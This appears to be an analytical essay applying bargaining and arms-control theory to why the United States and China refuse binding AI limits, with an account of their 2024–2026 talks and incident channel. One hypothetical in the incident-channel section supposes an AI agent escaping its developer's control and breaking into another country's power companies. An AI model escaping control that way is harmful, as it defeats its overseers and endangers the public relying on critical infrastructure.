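# Why rival powers that both fear AI risk still refuse binding international rules

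## The bargaining problem between a leader and a follower

International control of artificial intelligence would require states to accept binding obligations to one another that limit how they build and use the most capable AI systems. The United States, which leads in advanced AI, and China, which is catching up, matter most for any such rules. Both governments say the technology could be dangerous, but neither has accepted a binding rule that would slow its development.

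*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic study of AI pauses, starts from the worry that a government that restrains its own AI industry may lose its technological lead to a foreign programme. This explains why a state refuses to stop alone, but not why two states fail to stop together when each would prefer mutual restraint to a dangerous race. The same puzzle arises in naval building, nuclear weapons and trade, and the theory political scientists developed for those fields applies to AI with little change.

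### Two games of restraint

In the simplest version of the puzzle, each state can either hold back or race, which gives four possible outcomes. The values used here are invented and run from 0 (an AI catastrophe) to 100 (a safe victory in the race). If both states hold back, each gets 70. If both race, each gets 30, because racing costs a great deal and may end in disaster. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 25.

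The remaining case is a state that races while its rival holds back. Suppose the lone racer is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. Racing alone is then worth 90. Each state does better by racing, whatever it expects the other to do, because racing is worth 90 rather than 70 if the rival holds back, and 30 rather than 25 if the rival races. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which both states race and end up with 30, though both would have preferred the 70 they could have had by holding back.

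If the lone racer's risk of catastrophe rises to 40 percent, racing alone is worth only 60, less than the 70 from mutual restraint. Restraint then becomes the best reply to restraint, which makes the game a stag hunt. With these values, the switch happens at 30 percent.

| Outcome for a given state | Prisoners' dilemma (lone racer's risk 10%) | Stag hunt (lone racer's risk 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival holds back | 90 | 60 |
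| Both hold back | 70 | 70 |
| Both race | 30 | 30 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 25 | 25 |

Two governments that took the danger of AI seriously enough would have no reason to cheat on each other's restraint, but they might still fail to cooperate. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why using the stag hunt, which is named after a story of Rousseau's. Hunters who trap a stag together all eat well, but if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one may still leave because he fears that another might misunderstand the situation, give in to impulse at the sight of a rabbit, or suspect a third hunter of being about to leave.

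How much a state must trust its rival before holding back depends on how it fares if the rival does not hold back too. With the values in the right-hand column, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in three. If falling behind were as bad as the catastrophe, worth 0 instead of 25, that chance would have to be above three in four.

Jervis considered this fear of exploitation the strongest force behind the security dilemma, in which measures that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy threatened every state with a coast, overseas trade or colonies, whatever the British intended. Officials within one government can also disagree about how dangerous it would be to fall behind. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb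 thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that if the Soviets built it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

A shared fear of AI may not bring rivals together. Jervis argues that cooperation is easier when a state loses little if its rival cheats and a great deal if cooperation breaks down. Believing that AI is immensely powerful makes states more afraid of a race, which encourages cooperation, but it also makes them more afraid of losing the race, which discourages it. The game itself does not determine which effect is larger.

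Rivals can arm wastefully even when neither doubts the other's motives. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) derives this result from a feedback loop in which spending on deterrence makes the existing peace less valuable, so each side needs more arms to deter the other. Governments may even fail to notice the cooperative outcome. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, which considers what would follow if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but omits the possibility that neither would.

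States can escape the prisoners' dilemma if they face the same choice year after year. Each can then hold back because it expects cheating now to bring retaliation later, and the game comes to resemble a stag hunt. But someone has to detect the cheating while retaliation can still hurt, and, as Jervis stresses, leaders cannot bind their successors. Both states could also still end up racing. In Gan's model of an AI pause, mutual restraint can hold, but mutual racing is also an equilibrium.

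### Freeze, ceiling and ratio

In both games, restraint is a single option and the two players are equals. Real negotiators have to choose among many versions of restraint, and a leader and a follower will want different ones. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) makes this a general criticism of two-by-two games. He argues that there is nearly always more than one way to write an agreement, that the parties rank the versions differently, and that they have to settle on one before cheating becomes an issue.

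In a hypothetical case, the leader has 100 units of compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the follower has 25. A freeze would hold both at those levels. An equal ceiling would let both rise to the same level, say 120. A fixed ratio would split whatever total the treaty allowed 4:1, so the leader would get 400 of 500 units and the follower 100.

The freeze and the ratio both give the follower a fifth of the total, but the freeze stops the growth that makes AI dangerous. The ratio permits growth up to the agreed total, which widens the gap between the two sides from 75 units to 300. The ceiling has the most lopsided effects, although it looks the most even-handed. If each side could double its compute every year, the leader would reach the ceiling of 120 units after about three months and the follower after two years and three months. For the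 two years in between, the rule would restrain only the leader.

Whether either side should sign depends on what it expects without a deal. Suppose both governments are confident. The leader's government thinks that five years of racing would leave the follower with 10 percent of their combined compute, while the follower's government expects to have 40 percent. Both dislike the cost and danger of the race, and each would give up ten percentage points of its expected share to avoid it. The leader will then accept any deal that gives the follower up to 20 percent, but the follower will accept nothing under 30, so no deal is acceptable to both.

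| Formula | Leader's limit | Follower's limit | Follower's share | Leader's answer | Follower's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 25 | 20% | Just acceptable | Refuses |
| Equal ceiling of 120 | 120 | 120 | 50% | Refuses | Accepts |
| 4:1 ratio, total of 500 | 400 | 100 | 20% | Just acceptable | Refuses |

A cleverer formula for dividing the total would not produce a deal. The leader expects 90 percent and the follower expects 40, which exceeds the available 100 percent by 30 points. A deal is possible only if the concessions both sides would make for safety cover that excess, and here they add up to only 20 points. A treaty that gave the follower 25 percent, for example, would give it more than the leader would allow but less than the follower would accept, and the same is true of every other figure between 20 and 30.

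Greater fear or closer forecasts could make a deal possible. If each side feared the race enough to give up 20 points, both would accept any follower's share between 20 and 30 percent, including the share under the freeze. If both governments instead expected the follower to end up with 25 percent, they would accept any share from 15 to 35 percent even with the original ten points of fear. Shared fear of the technology pushes both sides towards agreement, but it has to outweigh their disagreement about who is winning.

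In the example, a share of compute stands for a share of power. This is a large simplification, and it matters for how each side sees the rule.

### Lock-in from both positions

A rule locks in one side's advantage if it makes that advantage last longer than it otherwise would. Judging whether a rule does this requires a forecast. If the follower is right that its share would have doubled from 20 to 40 percent, a freeze keeps it second for as long as the treaty runs. If the leader is right that the follower's share would have halved, the same freeze benefits the follower. The two delegations can therefore sincerely describe the same text in opposite terms.

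The leader also worries about lock-in. An equal ceiling would halt its progress while the follower catches up. Under any formula the follower may cheat, and secret progress would help it more if the leader has stopped than if the leader is still advancing. A limit on compute would also leave unrestricted many other factors that determine who benefits from AI, such as factories that make chips and machines, the supply of electricity, and how widely firms and public services use the technology. If the follower is stronger in those areas, the rule would limit the leader's main advantage while leaving the follower's intact.

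Such suspicions are plausible because states do draft limits this way. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a review of what governments want from such treaties, lists "advantage" as one of three standing aims, along with disarmament and stability. A state can pursue advantage by placing stricter limits on its rival than on itself, or by proposing nominally equal limits on a technology in which the rival does better. The review describes this as more than cynicism, because a government that believes peace depends on its own strength has a coherent reason to negotiate for advantage.

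*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard explanation for why the two sides do not simply pool their information until their forecasts agree. Each state knows things about its capabilities and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to misrepresent them. A follower whose chip programme has stalled gains nothing by admitting it in a negotiation about shares. A leader with an unreleased breakthrough may be unable to prove it without revealing part of it.

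Misplaced optimism convincingly explains delay, but it explains refusal over many years less well, for reasons that Powell (2006) sets out in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Rivals learn about each other over time. After some years of a civil war, for instance, both sides usually have a fair idea of each other's strength, yet many such wars continue. Powell's other example is Britain in 1939, which grew less willing to accommodate Hitler as it became surer of what he wanted. If better information can make a deal less likely, misplaced optimism can't be the only obstacle.

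### Relative gains and the commitment problem

One possible explanation is that states care about relative gains, meaning what they get from a deal compared with what the rival gets. The political scientist Joseph Grieco made the influential version of this argument in 1988. A state may turn down an agreement that would benefit it because the rival would gain more and could later use the difference against it. This concern should be strongest when there are only two competitors, because when there are several, a state that refuses a good deal with one risks falling behind the others.

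But if the only problem is that one side gains more, negotiators could divide the gains so that relative power stays the same, as the 4:1 ratio in the compute example appears to do. In his 1998 article, Fearon credits Duncan Snidal with noticing that defenders of the relative-gains argument had not explained why states could not find such a division. Grieco replied that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it is implausible to expect them to bargain the concern away as a matter of course. Fearon also found the evidence weak, because Grieco had documented hard bargaining between the United States and the European Community over trade barriers but had shown little sign that either feared future threats or extortion from the other.

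The remaining explanation, in Fearon's reading, is a commitment problem. A deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. Retaliation, the usual remedy for cheating, works poorly here because once the agreement has shifted the balance of power, the state that lost ground may no longer be able to retaliate effectively.

Powell worked out when such a shift is large enough to wreck a deal. In his model, two rivals divide a stream of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Either can at any time secure a share by force or some other means, but doing so destroys part of the benefits. The share each could secure changes over time. Powell had war chiefly in mind, but he also applied the reasoning to coups and to politicians who protect a policy from their successors. The model fits a technology race reasonably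 well.

Suppose two rivals could share AI benefits worth 100, and a race would destroy a fifth of them in expectation. The leader would have an 80 percent chance of winning a race now, so racing is worth 64 to the leader and 16 to the follower. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gave the leader 70 and the follower 30. But suppose that during a pause the follower builds chip factories and power stations that the agreement does not cover, until the odds in a later race are even. Racing would then be worth 40 to the follower, so it would insist on at least that much, leaving the leader with at most 60. The leader can expect 64 from racing now, so it races, and a fifth of the value is lost even though both governments understand the situation perfectly.

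In general, if conflict destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits and both sides care enough about the future, the deal fails when the rising side's chance of winning is expected to grow by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). In the example, the threshold is 25 percentage points and the shift is 30. If both sides had believed that a race would destroy 30 percent of the value, the threshold would have been about 43 points and the pause would have held. As in the bargaining over shares, fear of AI increases what a deal saves. This raises the threshold, but the deal still fails if the expected shift in power exceeds it.

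The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which rivals bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as territory. If each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the weaker side gives way step by step without a fight. Bargaining breaks down when a small concession makes those odds jump, as when the next strip of land includes a mountain pass. Powell shows that if fighting always destroys a real share of what is at stake, the jump has to be fairly large, more than the same *d*/(1 − *d*). A plausible counterpart in AI would be a system that could take over AI research and speed up all later progress. A follower that caught up gradually would pose a milder problem than one that might leap ahead within a few months.

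### Why a lasting rule is harder to agree

Rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time have more to lose from retaliation, which should make an arms control deal easier to enforce. Fearon's 1998 article shows that the same expectation can make the deal harder to reach. If a rule will last for decades, a slightly better version of it brings decades of slightly better results, so each side has a reason to hold out for better terms.

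In Fearon's model two versions of a deal are available and each state prefers a different one. The yearly benefit of cooperation is 1. State 1 gets *x* of it under its preferred version and *y* under the other, and state 2 gets the rest. Until one side gives in, the two pay yearly costs *c*₁ and *c*₂ for having no agreement. Each discounts the future at a rate *r*, which is low for patient governments. If the matter is not settled at once, the average wait is

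(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

In Fearon's illustration, the better version of the deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one, and the discount rate is 10 percent a year. The average wait for agreement is then one year, and the chance of agreement within that year is about 63 percent. With a discount rate of 2 percent, the same formula gives an average wait of five years and about an 18 percent chance of agreement in the first year. Fear of continuing without a deal (*c*₁ and *c*₂) shortens the wait, and a larger difference between the two versions lengthens it. These are the slowest outcomes the model allows. In others, one side may concede immediately.

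The evidence fits the theory loosely. States leave border disputes unresolved for generations, as Russia and Japan have done over the Kuriles, while central banks agree quickly on joint action to steady a currency for a few months. In the trade talks of the 1960s, the decisive concessions came only just before the American negotiators' authority expired. Fearon offers such comparisons as a preliminary assessment and concedes that leaders' patience is very hard to measure. The theory is also weaker where states can divide what is at stake in any proportion and know each other's limits, because standard bargaining models then predict immediate agreement. The models predict delay when only a few versions of a deal are feasible or when each side is unsure what the other would settle for.

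A rule on advanced AI looks hard to negotiate in nearly every respect. Both governments would expect it to shape their relative power for a long time, and each is unsure how much the other would concede. In talks among many states, a government has reason not to hold out too long because the others may go ahead without it, but any limit on the race between the two leading powers needs both of them. A treaty with a shorter term would lower the stakes of the bargaining, though it would also make cheating more attractive by weakening the prospect of future cooperation.

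Holding out for better terms can be a deliberate policy. In June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote in a memorandum that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished". The scholar Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred the risks of an unconstrained race to any agreement they could conceivably reach. Fearon instead reads the memorandum as evidence that Dulles wanted to end the race but expected better terms if he waited.

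### The objection from tilted terms

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, observe that even believers in nuclear superiority should prefer to have it at the lowest possible cost. Rivals could use a treaty to set the same balance of power that an arms race would produce, without the expense of the race. If both expect the race to leave the follower with 10 percent of the compute, they can sign a 90:10 treaty today. If the follower will not sign for so little, the leader can add compensation, such as trade concessions or access to its AI models for civilian use.

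The objection rules out the simplest explanation for refusal, that great powers reject limits because they like being ahead. Coe and Vaynman develop it with a model in which one state may secretly arm, the other decides how to respond, and the two can agree on monitoring. If monitoring could show whether a state was arming and reveal nothing else of military use, a deal would always be possible, even if a cheater could quickly acquire a decisive weapon and the other state would be slow to respond. A breakout is a secret or sudden violation meant to win an advantage before the other side can respond. With good enough monitoring, the victim of a breakout would be in the same position as if there had never been a deal, and both sides would have saved the cost of the race until then.

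One further condition that could explain refusal is a balance of power that keeps shifting while the treaty is in force. In Coe and Vaynman's model only arming changes the balance, so a treaty that stops the arming also stops the shift. A cap on compute would stop only part of the shift, because factories, electricity supply and adoption would keep changing. In the earlier example the leader could expect 64 from racing now and at most 60 from waiting. An irrevocable payment of 4 from the follower at the start would close the gap. A promise to pay the same amount over twenty years would not, because the follower would have a strong reason to stop paying once the odds had moved in its favor. The follower could also reduce the shift by agreeing to slow its own factory building, but inspectors would then have far more to check.

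Terms that nobody can verify have a similar effect, and an unequal split is harder to enforce than an equal one. In Fearon's model, the side with the smaller share loses less if the deal collapses, so it is quicker to cheat. Suppose that a state could gain ten times the deal's total yearly benefit for each year it cheated undetected, that a collapse would leave each side worse off by that total benefit every year, and that both sides discount the future at 10 percent a year. An equal split would then survive if each side could catch the other within about 18 months, while an 80:20 split would require detection within about 14 months.

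Coe and Vaynman add that monitoring has to be closer where cheating brings an advantage sooner, and that it is harder where military and civilian equipment look alike. Warships should therefore be easier to limit than cyber weapons. Compute is more like cyber weapons, because the same chips can serve customers or train a new model. Closer monitoring may also weaken the inspected state by exposing its secrets, which is how Coe and Vaynman explain why arms control is rare. Where governments expect that no deal can be enforced, Fearon would expect them to sign vague agreements, discuss how to make monitoring possible, or not bargain at all.

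The remaining factor is a lead that both sides believe to be decisive. Powell shows that the indivisibility of such a prize is not enough to block agreement. The rivals could in principle avoid the race by drawing lots, with odds that matched their chances of winning it, but the loser of the draw would have no reason to comply. Compensation has a similar problem, because a state with a decisive lead could take back whatever it had given. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this inability to make lasting promises also creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. That conclusion depends on how decisive the lead would really be, but the bargaining problem arises as long as governments believe it would be decisive.

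These explanations can look alike from outside because each ends in a refusal to sign. Fearon suggests a way to tell them apart. Leaders who want a far-reaching deal, and are held back only by the difficulty of verifying it, should be unhappy about that difficulty and working to reduce it. Dulles, by contrast, supported the 1955 "Open Skies" plan for mutual aerial inspection mainly because it would relieve public pressure for arms control while the United States continued an arms race in which it was doing well. The test is imperfect, because a government may also avoid inspection to protect its secrets. But a state that puts money and effort into ways to verify an AI limit is more likely to be facing an enforcement problem, while one that shows no interest in them is more likely to be waiting for a stronger position.

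## The US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese leaders or officials held five meetings between May 2024 and November 2026 that produced some result on AI. The two sides agreed to keep talking, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to keep humans involved in certain military decisions. None of these agreements is binding or limits how capable either country's AI systems may become.

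| Meeting | Result | Does it bind? | Does it limit capability? | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views | No | No | Nothing to check |
| Lima, November 2024 | Shared position that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No, a political statement | No, it concerns one use of AI | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Plan for government talks on AI | No | No | Yes, the talks happen or they do not |
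| Washington, September 2026 | Regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | No | No | Only in part, since silence may hide an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Understanding that humans take part in military decisions | No, and there is no published joint text | No, it concerns military uses | No |

### Geneva and Lima

The United States and China held their first intergovernmental talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks six months earlier, at a summit in California. American officials said beforehand that they did not expect a joint statement and would not negotiate over restrictions on technology exports. At the meeting, the American delegation objected to Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. China also wanted the United Nations to be the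 main forum for governing AI. The delegations issued no joint statement.

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The statement required no change in US policy, because the Pentagon had already adopted the same position in its 2022 review of nuclear forces. It also did not affect the balance between the two countries' AI industries.

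Neither country could verify the other's compliance without inspecting its nuclear command systems, which are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. Verification matters less here than in most arms control, because a leader who wants to stay in charge of his own weapons has reason to comply whatever the rival does. But a government that fears a first strike on its leadership might be tempted to cheat with a system that retaliates automatically.

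### From Beijing to Washington

AI returned to the agenda when President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, an account from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, the two presidents had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

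Academic opinion on the visit was mixed. Fudan University (2026) wrote that the visit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists in US–China technology relations, described the new channels for dialogue as having only "uncertain promise".

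In July, Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's return visit to the United States. They would be the first AI talks under the Trump administration, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted. Chinese state media and commentators took the American interest as a sign of weakness. According to Asia Times, they believed Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai.

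The September talks took place during an argument in the United States about whether to slow AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow development so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed. Trump replied the next day, during a visit to Ireland, that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that he also argued winning would help address the risks.

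A week later, American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI alongside trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid, in-depth and constructive. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the American side, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) contrasted the talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails at the same time.

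Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The two governments then announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

### Two texts of one agreement

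Each government published its own version of the September results. The White House released the American version late on 25 September in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's state visit. Xinhua published the Chinese version on 26 September as the seventh of eight points in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) puts the two passages side by side.

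| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits" | "exchange views on risks and benefits" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
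| Warnings | Channel for "SI incidents" | Channel for "AI incidents" |

The sentences are otherwise so similar that the two governments almost certainly agreed on the wording together. Neither passage contains a standard for AI models, any limit or an inspection procedure. The purpose both sides accepted was to exchange views, which a state can do fully while building whatever it likes.

The most visible difference is the American term "super intelligence", which the Trump administration uses for AI in general, including systems already in use. In technical writing, "superintelligence" usually means a system that far surpasses humans at nearly every intellectual task. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and on 29 September he signed an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order left the legal definition unchanged,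 according to "What's In A Name?" (November 2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. An American promise about "SI incidents" therefore applies to incidents involving any AI, including current systems.

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a looser statement from China's foreign ministry, whose spokesperson said that China "respects the U.S. formulation". Chinese official texts still use "artificial intelligence". The difference has had no substantive consequences so far, but it is a small sign of how difficult a treaty limiting AI would be, because the two governments would need to agree on a definition of the systems it covered.

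The incident channel is the most concrete result of the talks, but most of it is still undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what notice each side would give. By mid-November Bessent had said only that each government should be able to alert the other quickly when one of its models was involved in a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had announced which officials would run the channel or how they would respond to a warning.

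Some observers have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set up the hotline in 1963 with a signed memorandum, which specified teleprinters, a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a back-up radio link through Tangier. A 1971 agreement required them to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Neither document capped the number of weapons. Rivals can therefore accept precise, even binding, rules for warning each other without giving up a lead.

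An AI channel would be most useful for incidents that the sender wants the other side to know about. If an American AI agent escaped its developer's control and broke into Chinese power companies, Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that this was an accident. But a government could also launch such an attack on purpose and call it an accident, so the warning would need evidence to be believable, such as technical records from the developer, which might reveal how the model works. A government would have reason to conceal an incident that stayed inside a laboratory, because the rival would probably never learn of it otherwise and reporting it would expose a weakness or an unannounced capability.

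### Shenzhen and the road to Miami

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways of keeping human judgement in command. Its broader aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan did not include a commitment to slow AI development.

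Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from that interview: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no major military operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

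These are different rules. If a general ordered an operation and a drone chose its own targets without anyone approving them, the drone would break the first rule but could satisfy the third, because a human launched the operation. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved" either, so an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute might count as involved. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

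The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention an agreement on military AI. It reports that Xi called more generally for the two countries to guard together against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The omission does not show that Bessent was wrong, because governments choose what to include in such accounts, and the White House had left the AI dialogue out of its own summary in May. But when only one party has described an understanding, the other can depart from its terms with little accountability.

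The Shenzhen understanding would also be harder to keep than the Lima statement because it extends the same commitment to conventional forces. Leaders have little to gain from letting a machine decide on nuclear war, but in a conventional battle, weapons that don't wait for a human can act faster and keep working when the enemy jams their communications. So a state could gain from cheating, and its rival would have to tell from outside whether a person or a program had made a decision.

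The fourth Trump–Xi meeting of 2026 is due in mid-December, when the United States hosts the G20 leaders in Miami. The known unfinished business is tariff cuts on some $30 billion of imports from each side and the future of the tariff truce. In Shenzhen the two governments also agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The G20 is an unlikely place for binding AI rules because the United States, Stan reports, has asked it not to govern AI.

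### The reasons each government gives

One American reason, which Bessent gave in September, is that the United States cannot pause because China will not. This explains why Washington will not stop alone, as in both games in the previous section. It is an incomplete reason to reject a mutual pause, because it relies on a prediction about China that a negotiator could test by making an offer.

Trump's reasons for not working with China on AI would still apply if China made an offer. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him telling reporters on 26 September, two days after meeting Xi, that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". Asked about working with China, he answered, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," and "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US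 companies* reports that he has also said governing AI together with Xi would hurt American companies.

Wanting to stay ahead does not by itself explain the refusal, because a treaty could preserve a lead more cheaply than a race, as Coe and Vaynman point out. Trump would also have to believe that the lead will grow, that China would cheat, or that a treaty would expose American secrets. His remark about not opening up suggests the last of these. He was rejecting joint work rather than a mutual limit, but the same objection would apply to inspectors in American data centres.

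He has also cast doubt on the danger. In the same exchange with reporters, he compared fears about AI to climate change and the investigation of his 2016 campaign, both of which he has called hoaxes. At the White House meeting, however, he had told Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should strengthen their cooperation, according to Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report. It is unclear which statement reflects his view, but the answer matters for the bargaining. In Powell's model, a leader who thinks a race would destroy a fifth of the benefits will tolerate a shift of 25 percentage points in the follower's chance of winning, while one who thinks it would destroy only a twentieth will tolerate a shift of about five.

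The Trump administration also objects to global bodies making the rules. At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution". Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called earlier that day for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. After the Washington summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, supported the new dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This objection is weaker against a treaty between the two leading powers than against a UN body, because a bilateral treaty would not create a global regulator. However, Kratsios's warning applies to any dialogue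 that starts to produce rules.

Xi sounded more cooperative at the White House, where he said that the two countries were competitors in AI but had even more room to cooperate, and that each should use its strengths instead of guarding against the other. He wanted them to prevent misuse together and to keep the technology under human control. Gold (2026) argues in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the contrast showed how alone Trump was in wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is".

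But Xi's proposals would not slow China either. China could coordinate with other countries and keep AI under human control while still training larger models every year, and the official Chinese accounts of the 2026 meetings contain no offer of a cap, a pause or inspections. The phrase about guarding against each other is probably aimed in part at American chip restrictions. A country that is behind can sincerely want less friction and also expect to gain from it, because easier access to technology would help it catch up. Beijing also has reasons to be wary of a binding limit, including its long distrust of arms treaties with stronger powers. Before the September summit, each country saw the other as the obstacle to a common approach, according to the full title of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026).

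### The argument inside the United States

American analysts disagree about what to seek from these talks. Dodge and Hochberg oppose arms control for AI because, they argue, it would help China, which is behind. Whether they are right depends on how the limit is written. Their argument is strong against an equal ceiling, which would let China catch up, but it applies to a freeze only if the American lead is expected to grow.

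The talks have so far produced no arms control in this sense, so they offer only an indirect test. If Beijing agreed that a limit would work in its favour, it would probably ask for one. The published Chinese texts contain no such request, which is weak evidence against the idea that China is using the talks to halt American progress. It is weak because a government that expects a refusal may not ask, and Trump had ruled out slowing down before the summit began. His remarks about leading "by a lot" also suggest that American policy is already close to the view Dodge and Hochberg defend.

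The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, wants the United States to talk to China without signing anything. This is nearly what has happened, and it produced an agreement to exchange testing methods, a channel for communicating about incidents and an understanding on military AI, without reducing the American lead. The approach works best where each side would behave well anyway, as with human control of nuclear weapons.

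For an incident channel to work, officials need to know before a crisis what counts as an incident and whom to call, and an exchange of general statements has not settled either question. Both governments seem to accept the need for such preparation in military crises. In September their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The two governments would have to sign a similar document for AI, but it need not limit any model.

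Chris McGuire, a former US official who works on China and technology, prefers narrow talks under continued pressure. The week of the Shenzhen summit, which came close to a test of this approach, suggests that pressure and narrow agreement can coexist. On Monday 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. On Thursday Xi met Trump as planned, and by Bessent's account they reached the understanding on military AI.

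It is much less clear that the pressure helped. Xi may have wanted the understanding anyway, since it required little of China and he had been calling for human control of AI for months. Pressure could also make a wider deal harder. If China expects American restrictions to continue whatever it signs, it has less to gain from a limit and more reason to build an industry that does not depend on American chips. Chinese commentators predicted this response before the September summit. McGuire's approach fits the results well as long as the aims stay narrow, but nothing in the record shows that it could lead to a binding rule.

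The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants the talks to address how quickly the most capable AI models advance. This proposal is the furthest from what the talks have produced. No published text from any of the five meetings deals with speed, and Trump has publicly rejected the idea. But it has unusual support from the industry. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September that development should slow down, which weakened the argument that talk of a slowdown only serves the companies' foreign rivals.

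The United States and China have not held talks on the pace of AI development, but this does not show that such talks would fail. The American claim that China will not pause is untested because nobody has asked. Asking would carry risks, since a government might open talks to slow its rival's companies while continuing its own work in secret. But neither side would have to slow down before talking. The two governments could begin by comparing how they measure a model's capabilities, because they would need a common measure of progress to agree on a limit to its pace.

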